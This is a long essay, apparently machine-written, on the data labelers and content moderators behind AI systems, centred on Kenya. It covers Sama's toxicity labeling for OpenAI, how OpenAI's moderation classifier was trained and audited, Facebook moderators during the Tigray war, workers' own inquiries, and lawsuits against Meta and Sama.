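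The Las Vegas contractors openly criticized the San Francisco managers and sometimes disobeyed them. Like the Filipinos, they worked from home without benefits, but the attempt to give them a family culture had largely failed. They also earned $10 an hour, near the American minimum wage, and spent their days calming angry customers. The Filipinos had jobs that many considered better than the local alternatives, which would give them reason to avoid conflict whether or not they felt grateful. The difference between the teams suggests that gratitude matters, but fear of losing a good job could also explain it. Fear is less likely to be the whole explanation for the Filipinos' praise because the survey was anonymous, although it asked whether they would recommend the job, not whether they agreed with its rules.

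Annotators in India had reasons other than gratitude to keep quiet. Ram, for example, wanted to avoid a lecture. About a third of the annotators in Wang and colleagues' study had lost a job during the pandemic, and one woman expected companies to fire people as soon as a project ended. Annotators typically stayed for only 12 to 18 months, so they had little time to change a client's mind.

Attachment to the work may even encourage objections. The man who argued about dry grass also said he was proud of data labeling, because AI systems can't work without it. He probably wouldn't have thought about the car's distance from a fence if he hadn't cared how it used his labels. He didn't describe feeling indebted to the client, though. A worker who felt indebted might behave differently, but none of the three studies describes someone who thought a labeling rule was wrong and kept quiet out of gratitude.

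At AllDone, loyalty eventually gave some workers grounds to object. After Shestakofsky left, the company hired more experienced managers, and the leader of the new Utah office told visiting Filipino managers that "we're a sports team, not a family." Three of the visitors, who had worked with Shestakofsky, were unhappy about this. One of them, Rebecca, told a new colleague from San Francisco that maintaining the culture was important. She was asking the company to keep its promises about how it treated people, not disputing any content rule. When Shestakofsky asked the three managers whether Carter knew that some people disliked working with the new leader, they said they didn't know.

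## Nairobi: labeling harmful text for OpenAI

Like AllDone, Sama made moral claims about itself as an employer. The impact sourcing company markets itself as an "ethical AI" firm and says it has helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending Sama's workers in Kenya tens of thousands of passages, some of which described murder, torture and child sexual abuse in graphic detail. OpenAI, which released ChatGPT a year later, wanted the passages labeled so that it could train a program to recognize such material.

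For his TIME magazine article about the project, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) read hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviewed four Sama employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods.

### What the workers and the companies dispute

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021 for labeling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama put around three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject. The companies contest much of the rest:

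| | Employees or internal documents | The companies |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 (Sama) |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 (Sama) |
| Counseling | Rare, and for some only in groups | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time (Sama) |
| Value of the contracts | About $200,000 as signed | About $150,000 over the partnership (OpenAI) |
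| Reason for the early end | TIME's report on Sama's work for Facebook | Illegal categories in an image project (Sama) |

The number of passages per shift matters most for moral judgment. A worker has a little over two minutes for each passage at 250 a shift, and more than seven and a half at 70. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words, and reading 1,000 words at four words a second takes more than four minutes. On the employees' figures, she would have to skim a long passage or make up the time on shorter ones, whereas on Sama's she would have over three minutes left to think after reading 1,000 words.

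The payments don't show who is right. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, so $150,000 would have paid for 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 shifts. Workers would have produced roughly 93,000 labels at 70 passages a shift, or 200,000 at 150. "Tens of thousands" of passages would fit Sama's figure if one person labeled each passage, and could fit the employees' figure if three people did.

The most junior labelers earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit and a commission for accuracy and speed. Meeting every target raised their take-home pay from $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, which added about a dollar a shift. At the time, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Sama replied that the $12.50 also had to cover offices, quality analysts and team leaders, but wouldn't say which jobs paid close to $3.74. OpenAI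 said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and counseling. If so, the pressure for speed came from the vendor, as did some of the pressure for accuracy in the Indian annotation offices.

The text-labeling project ended eight months early. In February 2022, Sama began a pilot for a separate OpenAI project to collect sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 images, some of which a billing document classed as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the work began. It said its East Africa team raised concerns with executives, who stopped the pilot, canceled all other work for OpenAI and dismissed employees who hadn't vetted the request properly. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication and said it hadn't opened the files.

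Four employees said managers gave them another reason for the decision, which was TIME's February 14 investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Three days after the investigation was published, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Both reasons may be true, since a company already facing bad publicity would be quicker to drop a client that seemed to want illegal images.

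Sama's human resources staff told the text labelers that the company didn't want to expose them to such content again. One employee recalled answering that the work was "a way to provide for our families." Whatever their motives, Sama's executives made the moral decision to stop, and the workers this was supposed to protect lost income. Most moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs.

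### From labels to a safety classifier

OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's employees had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which the company eventually built into ChatGPT. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI built such a classifier in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They don't name a vendor, and their categories for text don't match the codes for images in Sama's billing document. For example, child sexual abuse is C4 in the billing document, while sexual content involving minors is S3 in the paper. The labels from Nairobi may have been used for this classifier or a different one.

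Markov and colleagues divide undesired text into sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three have levels of severity:

- **Sexual content:** S3 involves minors. S2 describes acts that could be illegal in real life, a definition that corresponds most closely to US law. S1 is erotic but describes nothing illegal. S0, such as medical or educational material, is acceptable.
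- **Hateful content:** H2 threatens a group or calls for violence against it. H1 covers derogatory stereotypes and support for hateful statements. H0 is acceptable and includes neutral mentions of a group, as well as hateful words quoted for the sake of comment.
- **Violence:** V2 is extremely graphic. V1 threatens or supports violence. V0, a neutral description in context, is acceptable.

The insult about people from the coast looks like H1 because it is a derogatory stereotype. But Markov and colleagues define hateful content as abuse of "specific chosen groups", so the label depends on whether the taxonomy's writers included people from a region among those groups.

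The classifier is a small language model that gives any text a probability for each of eight labels: the five main categories plus S3, H2 and V2. OpenAI trained it in rounds. In each round, the existing version scored a large random sample of text from OpenAI's customers. The researchers then selected some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Annotators labeled these texts, and the researchers trained a new version on the enlarged dataset.

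This method finds rare kinds of harm efficiently. In one test, about 40 percent of the texts it selected received at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4 percent of texts chosen at random. Annotators therefore read harmful text about twelve times as often. They also get more borderline cases, where they are most likely to need their own judgment.

### Who settled the hard cases

Markov and colleagues wanted annotators to use as little of that judgment as possible, because inconsistent labels make the model harder to train. OpenAI held regular calibration sessions to discuss ambiguous texts and cases where the vendors' annotators disagreed with its own auditors. After these sessions, the researchers added examples and made the definitions more precise.

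They also had to decide how to measure annotators' accuracy. Simple agreement with the auditors was misleading because harmful text is so rare. Only 0.17 percent of the randomly selected texts were hateful, so an annotator who never marked anything as hateful could agree with the auditors 99.83 percent of the time. Instead, the auditors checked 20 texts for each category: ten that annotators had marked as undesired and ten to which the classifier gave a probability above 50 percent. The researchers used the results to calculate an F1 score:

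F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the annotators' "hateful" labels that the auditors accept. Recall is the share of texts the auditors consider hateful that the annotators marked. Suppose the auditors accept eight of the first ten labels. They consider seven of the other ten texts hateful, and the annotators had marked five of those seven. The annotators then have 13 correct labels, two false alarms and two misses, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.87.

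This calculation treats the auditor's label as the truth. If an annotator from the coast marks the burglary insult as hateful and the auditor sees only a weak joke, the annotator's answer counts as a false alarm. The researchers treated low scores in a category as a reason to retrain annotators. Annotators may have had more influence in the calibration sessions, where a disagreement could change the instructions, but Markov and colleagues don't report how often an annotator changed an auditor's mind.

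"A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World" acknowledges the problem with treating one answer as correct. It cites a 2016 study by Waseem, in which feminist and antiracist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about hate speech, and repeats Denton and colleagues' concern about majority votes. It also notes that much of the data came from a US-centric context and that only about 5 percent of the training samples weren't in English. Yet OpenAI's main remedy for inconsistent labels was to write more precise rules. Such rules can bring a Kenyan annotator into agreement with an American auditor, but they still reflect an American perspective.

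A classifier can also apply a standard that nobody chose. Markov and colleagues found that theirs could classify the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hateful. The phrase occurred in 21 training examples, 17 of which were undesired, so the model had probably learned to associate it with hate. An earlier version classified "black women." as hateful with high confidence. This could happen even if no annotator considered either phrase hateful. To reduce such errors, the researchers added 69,000 artificial examples, including the same insult applied to a group of people and to an object such as a blanket. The classifier's performance on hateful content improved, but they couldn't fully remove the bias.

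### A passage about consent

In early March 2022, after Sama had decided to end the work, one of its employees was labeling a sexually explicit story about a comic book character. According to Perrigo, the story makes clear at the beginning that the character is being raped, but the character later begins to reciprocate. The employee asked OpenAI's researchers whether she should label the passage as sexual violence.

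Part of her difficulty was that the format required one answer for a story that changes partway through. A rule that any nonconsensual act makes the whole passage sexual violence would have settled the question, and so would a rule that only the overall impression counts. Either rule would be easy to apply, but someone would first have to make a moral choice between them.

Annotators could reasonably disagree about that choice. One might argue that nothing a victim does later can make the first act consensual. Another might think the ending makes the story worse, because it presents rape as something a victim may come to want. Both would label the passage as sexual violence, but for different reasons that the label wouldn't record. A third, who thinks readers of erotic fiction understand it as fantasy, might leave the label off.

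Markov and colleagues' definition of S2 would give a fairly clear answer, because the act at the beginning would be illegal in real life. With this definition, annotators judge whether an act is illegal in a particular country, rather than whether it is wrong. That makes labels more consistent, but it also gives American lawmakers some influence over annotators' judgments in Nairobi. The Sama employee's guideline may not have contained such a definition, and if it did, it evidently hadn't resolved her doubt.

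Like the annotators in Buenos Aires, who sent questions to the client when the guideline didn't cover a case, she asked OpenAI instead of guessing what it would value. Perrigo found no reply in the document. OpenAI declined to comment and the employee didn't respond to an interview request, so neither her own view nor the final label is public. If OpenAI did answer, a researcher's opinion about one story could have become the rule for every similar passage.

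### Could workers refuse the material?

A worker might also object to reading such a story at all. OpenAI told Perrigo it had understood that Sama's workers could opt out of any work "without penalization" and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content. Markov and colleagues write that counselors vetted annotators at OpenAI's vendors, and that annotators learned about the risks before agreeing to the work and could withdraw at any time.

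Workers on the OpenAI account gave a very different description. In 2023, they petitioned Kenya's Parliament to investigate their conditions. In *It's destroyed me completely*, Rowe (2023) reported for the Guardian their complaints that nobody had adequately warned them how brutal some of the texts and images would be, and that they had received inadequate psychological support or none. One of the employees Perrigo interviewed had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse involving an animal and a child, and called the experience "torture."

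*It's destroyed me completely* reports that, according to the petitioners, 51 moderators worked on the account. Perrigo counted about three dozen, but only in the three text teams, so the higher figure may include people who worked on images or replaced others who left.

Even a formal right to opt out would probably have cost workers money to use. The $70 bonus for explicit material made up 29 percent of a junior labeler's monthly pay before commission. The workers who moved to other projects in 2022 lost it, and anyone who moved earlier because she couldn't bear the texts would presumably have lost it too. Whatever OpenAI had understood about opting out, the bonus that compensated people for distressing work also penalized those who refused it.

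The petition, these workers' best-known protest, was about how Sama and OpenAI treated them and did not address whether the labels were right. Workers with nightmares understandably had more urgent concerns than the boundary between S1 and S2. The petition is therefore little evidence of whether they agreed with the definitions they applied.

### Insecure work and the freedom to disagree

Muldoon and colleagues visited three Sama centers in Kenya and Uganda in April and May 2023 for Fairwork, a project that investigates working conditions and presses companies to improve them. They describe low wages, insecure work, tight discipline and gender-based harassment. Sama had planned to finish its last text labeling and content moderation that March, so their findings are better evidence about the employer than about the OpenAI project. Sama's managers had invited Fairwork in, and at first the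 company appeared to meet none of Fairwork's principles for AI work, according to FES's *The Unmagical World of AI*. Sama made many changes after seeing the preliminary results, but the published findings describe the company before it made them.

Very short contracts seem to have been especially common at Sama. In a survey of 81 African data workers by Pidoux and colleagues, almost all who reported contracts of less than three months had worked there. Because such contracts come up for renewal often, workers have more reason to protect their scores by giving the answers auditors expect.

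The vendor's position is also insecure. Muldoon and colleagues argue that clients can easily move this kind of work between firms, and that small cost differences can send a contract to another part of the world. They use this to explain low pay and short contracts, but it could also discourage a vendor from passing on workers' objections. A manager who keeps telling a client that its definition of hate speech is too narrow risks seeming more troublesome than a competitor who just delivers the labels.

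Insecurity doesn't stop everyone from raising concerns. The employee who asked about consent raised a moral difficulty directly with OpenAI's researchers, and Sama says its East Africa team objected to the image project. But the employee was asking OpenAI to interpret a rule, which accepts OpenAI's authority to decide the answer, and the East Africa team could point to the law. Neither had to tell OpenAI that one of its definitions was morally wrong.

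More recent testimony describes what can happen to workers whose answers differ from the expected ones. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) borrows researchers' phrase "regime of entrapment" for the practice of recruiting people with the promise of "jobs of the future" and then keeping them in stressful, badly paid work controlled by opaque software. Some moderators spend months "on the bench", when the vendor suspends them without pay but expects them to remain available. Noncompete clauses and a lack of recognized qualifications make it harder to leave. One accounting graduate had spent eight years in data work.

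Vivian (a pseudonym), who worked for a large American-owned outsourcing firm in Nairobi, said that "disagreements with automated quality assessments" could affect bonuses, shifts and job security. She may have meant disputing the assessments or only giving answers that differed from the software's. In the second case, a moderator could lose money for a moral judgment without disputing the assessment. AlgorithmWatch gathered its testimony partly through a survey shared in Telegram and WhatsApp groups, where people with grievances were probably more likely to respond. Its account is therefore better evidence that such penalties occur than of how common they are.

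In BehanBox's *Data Work Under Big Tech Is A Form Of Modern Slavery* (2026), Joan Kinyua, a former annotator turned activist, said her quality scores fell from 100 percent to 56 percent after she spoke up. If the scores measured only her labels, speaking up shouldn't have affected them. But a harder task or a new rule could also have caused the drop, and an outsider would need to see the labels to tell why the scores fell.

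Kinyua also worked for Remotasks, which belonged to Scale AI. Workers there told CBS News that they had no way to complain. One said the platform would close accounts just before payday and accuse the workers of violating a policy. The company replied that it had paid for all work that followed its guidelines. But the company that owed the money also decided whether the work had followed them, and a worker in this position would want to dispute that decision.

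Some workers can't easily check what they agreed to when they took the job. James Oyange and coauthors (2026) used European data protection law to obtain employment contracts and nondisclosure agreements that moderators in Kenya and Nigeria had never received. A moderator without a copy of her contract may not know whether she can refuse a task, or what she risks by discussing the task with a lawyer.

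Aman, another pseudonymous moderator who spoke to AlgorithmWatch, comes from Tigray, the Ethiopian region where war broke out in 2020. During the conflict he had to review posts about it, many so ambiguous that he found it hard to tell hate speech from news reporting. The system required an immediate yes or no. He said the difficulty lowered moderators' competency ratings and bonuses. Someone from Tigray might recognize a threat that an outsider would miss, but the scoring gave him no extra time to use that knowledge and counted a hard decision about his own region the same as an easy one about spam.

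## Kenyan workers' own inquiries and testimony

AlgorithmWatch decided which parts of Aman's testimony to publish. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project that recruited its first workers in 2023, moderators and annotators instead interview their own colleagues and present the results themselves. Several of the Kenyan pieces describe doing work that conflicts with one's loyalties or faith.

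### From Marx's questionnaire to paid researchers

In a workers' inquiry, people design and carry out research on their own workplace. The idea goes back to 1880, when Karl Marx put 100 questions to French workers about their daily conditions. He argued that only workers could fully describe what they endured, and he hoped that answering would make them more politically aware. Notes from Below's *What is workers' inquiry?* distinguishes inquiry "from above", which uses traditional research methods to gain access to a workplace, from inquiry "from below", in which workers help lead the research. Milagros Miceli, who studied the annotators in Buenos Aires and Sofia as an outsider, now leads the Data Workers' Inquiry, an inquiry from below.

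Miceli, Dinika and colleagues call their method Workers' Inquiry as a Research Methodology (*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, 2025). By 2025 they had worked with 25 people from ten countries. They recruited only people who did data work and took some part in organizing workers. The project invited each person to spend 50 to 70 hours on an inquiry at €35 an hour, the entry-level rate for researchers at a German academic institution. A Sama moderator on $1.50 an hour would need more than six months of 40-hour weeks to earn the €1,750 that the project paid for 50 hours.

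The workers choose their own questions and formats, and they own what they produce. The organizers train them in research methods, pair each with an adviser and give them a budget to pay interviewees and illustrators. Lawyers check every piece before publication. The first 21 works included comics, podcasts, films and written reports. Three Facebook moderators in Germany adapted Marx's questionnaire to their own job and used it to interview colleagues for a podcast.

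Miceli and colleagues want researchers to recognize workers' "epistemic authority", or their standing as experts on their own work. They claim that workers' experiences and analyses offer the most effective way to understand and improve the conditions in which people develop AI, but they support this with three examples from the project and no comparison with other methods. The practical benefits are easier to see. While interviewing migrant women who had moderated at Sama, Botlhokwa Ranta learned that some dismissed workers were stranded in Nairobi, and the project helped set up a fund that got 11 women home.

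Marx wanted to know what work did to workers, and inquiries in that tradition are more likely to cover a moderator's pay and health than how she decides that a post is hateful. Most of the Kenyan pieces are therefore about harm, and readers have to look for moral judgments in accounts of exhaustion and illness.

### Judging posts from a war at home

Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, a former newspaper reporter from Ethiopia, moderated Facebook posts for Sama from March 2021 until the company laid off 260 moderators in January 2023. Her report, *Content moderation* (2024), draws on her own experience and on interviews and questionnaires with more than 15 people, mostly former colleagues, whom she gave pseudonyms.

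When war began in Tigray in November 2020, Sama had Amharic and Oromo speakers but no team for Tigrinya, the region's main language. It hired eight Tigrinya speakers the following March and another twelve in 2022. One of them, Arsema Araya, had escaped the bombing of Mekelle, Tigray's capital, and heard about the job about two weeks after reaching Nairobi. Several moderators reviewed footage of killings in Tigray without knowing whether their own families were alive.

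Sama treated its Amharic and Tigrinya speakers, about 38 people, as a single team. Gebrekidan writes that these moderators came from both the perpetrators and the victims of the war, though a person's language doesn't reveal which side they support. Every two weeks the moderators met for a calibration session to discuss posts they had disagreed on. Gebrekidan calls these sessions "another war zone" and says that Sama's management couldn't resolve some of the disputes.

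OpenAI's researchers used such sessions to make their definitions more precise. Precise definitions help when people disagree about what a word covers, but in a war, two moderators may accept the same definition of incitement and still disagree about the facts, such as whether the man named in a post is a spy.

The killing of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in the Ethiopian city of Bahir Dar, illustrates the problem. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) recounts that Facebook posts in 2021 said he was Tigrayan and accused him of ties to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party fighting the government. Users called him a "snake". Three weeks after the first post, men followed him home and shot him dead. A moderator who knew little about Ethiopia might have seen a political accusation. One from Tigray would probably have recognized a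 threat, and one who believed the accusation might have thought the public deserved a warning. Gebrekidan mentions the killing but doesn't say whether anyone on her team had reviewed the posts.

None of these moderators could change the rules. Gebrekidan writes that experts in Dublin amended Facebook's standards, and that new policies reached the moderators through a subject matter expert and a quality analyst. According to Gathimba, Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful and inciting posts because it wanted to protect its user engagement metrics. One of its Ethiopian partner organizations said that when it reported posts, Facebook's staff replied that they were not "arbiters of truth". If the moderators' instructions reflected the same reluctance to remove posts, moderators from Tigray had to leave up posts that endangered their own relatives. Gebrekidan's account of the arguments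 over hate speech policy makes this plausible, but she doesn't describe a specific post that a moderator wanted to remove but had to leave up under the rules. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says it has invested heavily in moderation and works with partners who have local expertise.

The scoring also discouraged moderators from following their own judgment. They had 50 seconds for each post, more than twice as long as the Indian moderators who handled 1,500 items a shift. If their accuracy fell below 90 percent, they lost a quarterly bonus of $100, about an eighth of their basic pay. During the war, violent and hateful posts made up much of what the Tigrinya speakers reviewed, so anyone who regularly departed from the policy on those posts would soon have fallen below 90 percent. Gebrekidan also writes that each team had one quality analyst. If the analyst came from one side of the war,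 moderators from the other side could easily have seen corrections as partisan.

Facebook also used these moderators' decisions to train its automatic detection systems, so a view that prevailed in Nairobi could still influence what the software removed after the people who had argued about it had left the job.

Gebrekidan later helped write a study of posts about the war. It criticized platforms for favoring "superficial cultural awareness" and dominant languages, allAfrica reports in *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War*. Data & Society's *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* argues that moderators need cultural expertise to identify incitement in multiethnic societies, though they can usually identify adult content without special knowledge. This advice is sensible, but the calibration sessions show why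 it is hard to follow: the people who best understood the posts also had the most at stake in the war. Replacing them with outsiders wouldn't make the decisions neutral, since an outsider who fails to recognize a threat will leave it up. It would probably be better for people from both sides to review disputed posts, with more than 50 seconds to do it, and to keep a record of their disagreements.

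Other moderators were sure of the right decision but still troubled by it. Ajab Gatoni, a Kenyan mother, said the worst thing about videos of child rape was that she could only watch, "action the ticket" and go on working. She agreed with the guideline that the video should come down, but she also felt she should help the child, which she had no way of doing.

Chukwu Akinyemi, a Nigerian who described himself as "a good Christian", said that three years of explicit material had left him addicted to masturbation, alcohol and drugs, and that he now saw himself as "a wicked man". The directors of *The Cleaners* presented faith as something that helps moderators in Manila endure the work, but Akinyemi's faith seems to have given him a further reason to be ashamed of what the work had done to him. He didn't say that his faith had affected which posts he removed.

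### Professions of love at five cents a message

Michael Geoffrey Asia had to do something he considered wrong, not just permit it. He had trained for a career in air cargo, but the only job he could find was labeling data at Sama, where the pay didn't cover his family's basic needs. *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (Asia, 2025) describes the second job he took, at New Media Services, where he sent romantic and sexual messages to strangers under false identities. On the same day he might play both Jessica, a lesbian student in California, and Joe, a gay man in Florida. Several operators shared each persona, so he often had to continue someone else's conversation without the customer noticing.

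He earned five cents a message. To make $1.50 an hour, he would have had to send a message of the required length every two minutes. He couldn't reveal anything true about himself, and the platform didn't let him refuse or skip a conversation.

Asia's faith had taught him that intimacy is sacred and that deception harms both the liar and the person deceived. He kept lying to customers because, as he puts it, "bills don't wait for convictions." A nondisclosure agreement kept him from telling his wife about the job, and she thought he was fixing computer servers. He helped run services at his church and felt guilty each time he went. One of the seven colleagues he interviewed said the job had badly affected her own ministry.

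Few workers in these studies object to a rule on religious grounds as firmly as Asia does, but he still followed it. Max Breen, who left up blackface videos against his own judgment, could tell himself that someone else had made them, whereas Asia wrote the lies himself. Asia also describes his revulsion at answering men's sexual requests as if he were a willing woman. He presents this mainly as a matter of consent, because he wanted to stop and wasn't allowed to, though some readers who share his objection to lying may suspect prejudice against gay men.

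He began to suspect that the company was using his messages to train AI companions, or that customers already believed they were talking to one. Some customers asked whether he was real, and the platform recorded his messages and tracked which words kept people engaged. The company never told him whether he was right. If it was using his messages for training, a chatbot may have learned to declare love from messages he thought it was wrong to write. The training data would include the affection that customers wanted and the company sold, but not his objection to writing it.

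The role also affected how he thought of himself. When the platform asked him to prove he was human, he began defending the persona he was playing and explaining why he was a "real woman".

### What the other Kenyan pieces ask for

Richard Mathenge, a former annotator and team leader at Sama, helped found the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. He interviews three other former Sama workers in *Data Workers Organizing*, a documentary about how the union began. He writes in the introduction that people struggle to believe companies that call themselves ethical are capable of "such evil". He criticizes the employer on moral grounds rather than what the guidelines allow.

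Mathenge asks for living wages, transparent pay, training, fair recruitment and a role for unions. None of these demands directly concerns the content of the rules, although a union could raise that too. Workers who can't pay the rent understandably put wages first. He also wants performance-based incentives. If a company measured performance by accuracy, as Sama did for its quarterly bonus, these would reward workers for keeping their moral disagreements out of the labels, though he may have a fairer measure in mind.

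Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a former moderator and registered clinical psychologist, designed a mental health program for data workers, which the Data Workers' Inquiry published. Gebrekidan's interviewees wanted something better than Sama's counseling. They said the counselors weren't qualified, told them to stop internalizing what they saw, and spied on them for the company. A moderator who believes her counselor is spying on her can hardly tell that counselor she thinks a rule is wrong.

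Better counseling would make that conversation safer, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement. Someone who is upset because a policy allowed a threat against her town to stay online may be right about the policy. Counseling that helps her sleep is worthwhile, but it wouldn't remove the threat.

Meta's replies concern working conditions. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New report alleges that big tech companies tend to be secretive* records Meta's statement that it requires its partners to provide "industry-leading conditions". According to Outsource Accelerator, an industry news site, Meta also says that these partners offer counseling and healthcare and pay above local industry standards. Even if these statements are true, moderators could still have had good reason to object to the rules.

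Mophat Okinyi studied how Kenyan workers were affected when Remotasks closed thousands of accounts belonging to workers in African countries in March 2024. The closure could also have affected the labels. To the extent that annotators' values enter the data, a platform that drops workers from a whole region removes that region's values from later datasets. This can happen without any change to the guidelines or any dispute over them.

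### How far to trust the testimony

Moderators probably told Gebrekidan things they wouldn't have told a visiting academic, because she had done the same job and could protect their names. Muldoon and colleagues, by contrast, held most of their Sama interviews in the company's meeting rooms. Some outside reporting supports Gebrekidan's account. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein 2023) describes a Sama moderator who saw his friends' faces in the material a few weeks after he started. Aman gave AlgorithmWatch a similar account of ambiguous posts about Tigray. But these accounts may not be fully independent, because so few people did this work that some may have spoken to more than one researcher or journalist.

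The Inquiry's organizers recruited authors with organizing experience, partly to protect them, because such people understand the risks of speaking out. This made them unlikely to recruit anyone like Ali in Sofia, who saw nothing to question in the client's categories. The Kenyan pieces are good evidence that some workers felt severe moral conflicts, but they don't establish how common these conflicts were. The selection didn't guarantee political agreement, though. One of the project's researchers openly supported neoliberal economic policies, which made the organizers uncomfortable.

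Some authors also have a stake in the disputes they describe. Gebrekidan lost her job in the layoffs that the moderators are challenging in court. Bot Populi's short biography, *Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan*, says that Sama laid her off for trying to form a union, whereas Sama told the moderators that Meta had ended its contract. Her grievance is a reason to look for independent evidence of the companies' motives, though it doesn't make her unreliable. Fairwork's own assessment of Sama (2025) presents the most serious charges, including risks of forced labor, as workers' allegations.

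Gebrekidan's report also gives only one side of the calibration sessions. The Amharic-team moderator she quotes, Anteneh Yegezu, talks about low pay and horrifying images, but not about the arguments over hate speech. He or his colleagues might have said that Tigrayan moderators wanted to delete legitimate criticism of the Tigray People's Liberation Front. Gebrekidan also makes at least one mistake with dates. She writes that Sama hired its first Tigrinya speakers a year after the war started, but by her own dates the gap was about four months.

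The written reports don't follow any single post from the rule to the moderator's decision and any correction, which is their most important limitation as evidence of whose values the labels carry. The workers were mostly recalling years of work after they had left, and by then they had discussed their employers' wrongs with one another at length. This may have sharpened their memories of some conflicts and made them less likely to recall the many decisions that never troubled them.

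The organizers also influenced the pieces. Miceli and colleagues acknowledge that they helped structure and edit them, and that each intervention risked diluting the worker's voice.

### Associations and lawsuits, 2022 to 2026

Public testimony had some effect in Nairobi before the Inquiry began. Gebrekidan writes that Sama raised moderators' monthly pay from about 40,000 to 60,000 shillings after TIME reported on its Facebook work in February 2022. The company also warned moderators not to speak to the media.

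Kenyan annotators have since formed the Data Labelers Association, whose campaign for better conditions Koebler covered in 2026. Asia thanks the association in his essay, and Joan Kinyua's piece for the Inquiry concerns a partnership between the two groups. Moderators and annotators don't always see themselves as doing the same job. Miceli and colleagues found that some Kenyan moderators called themselves tech workers, while a group of annotators on online platforms thought moderators were better protected than they were.

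AlgorithmWatch's survey helps explain why organizing is difficult. A moderator left "on the bench" waits for work that may never come and can't easily look for another job in the meantime, so she has a strong reason to avoid a reputation for arguing about wages or hate speech rules.

Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator whom Sama had fired after he tried to organize a strike, sued in May 2022. Another 43 moderators brought a case in March 2023, as Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) recount in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*. They argued that Meta was responsible for their working conditions because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. By 2024 the group had grown to 184, according to Nation's *Need to protect tech workers*. Meta and Sama argued that Kenyan courts had no power to hear the case, but the courts repeatedly rejected this argument.

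This legal argument gives the moderators a reason to emphasize Meta's control in their testimony and say little about the decisions they made for themselves. The more closely Meta controlled their work, the stronger their claim that it owed them an employer's duties. Meta has the opposite incentive, because it wants to show that Sama was in charge. There is good evidence that Meta controlled content decisions, since it set the standards and, by Gebrekidan's account, tracked each moderator's performance in its own software. But a court could find that Meta controlled how moderators judged posts without finding that it employed them.

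In August 2026, 30 former moderators sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million per moderator. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that one of them accused the companies of intimidation and of dismissing anyone who did not comply. For *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (2026), Odongo examined court records, sworn statements and internal emails. If any of those emails concern disputed posts, they might show how managers responded to a moderator who objected to a rule, which testimony alone rarely shows.

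That November, the Oversight Lab, a human rights organization, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). The Kenyan government has reasons to be cautious about these demands. In April, Sama had announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a Meta contract it had tried to keep (Capital FM, 2026, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*). Gathimba argues that the government wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has effectively taken Meta's side.

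A separate lawsuit concerns what Facebook left online rather than how companies treated moderators. Meareg Amare's son Abrham, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group, sued Meta in December 2022. Facebook posts had falsely accused Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, of being a Tigrayan agent. The plaintiffs allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the war. According to Crisis Group, they want equitable moderation across languages and about $2.4 billion for victims.

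Kenya's High Court rejected Meta's argument that the case belonged in an American court, because Facebook had a content review center in Nairobi when the plaintiffs filed their petition. The court could therefore examine the results of rules over which the center's moderators had little say. It scheduled a hearing for November 12, 2026, on Meta's objections to new evidence the plaintiffs wanted to add.

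## The preference labels behind chat assistants: whose values they carry

A rater's choice between two chatbot answers is harder to examine than a moderator's decision to leave a Facebook post online. The judges in Nairobi can at least read those posts, but a reward model combines each rater's choice with thousands of others, and companies seldom publish the individual choices. Fieldworkers have hardly ever watched raters make these choices, so outsiders depend mostly on developers' papers about their own methods. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

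### InstructGPT's labelers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. They wrote sample answers for a language model to imitate and ranked answers the model had produced. Assistants in 2026 may have quite different raters, but few companies have since disclosed as much about who rates their assistants.

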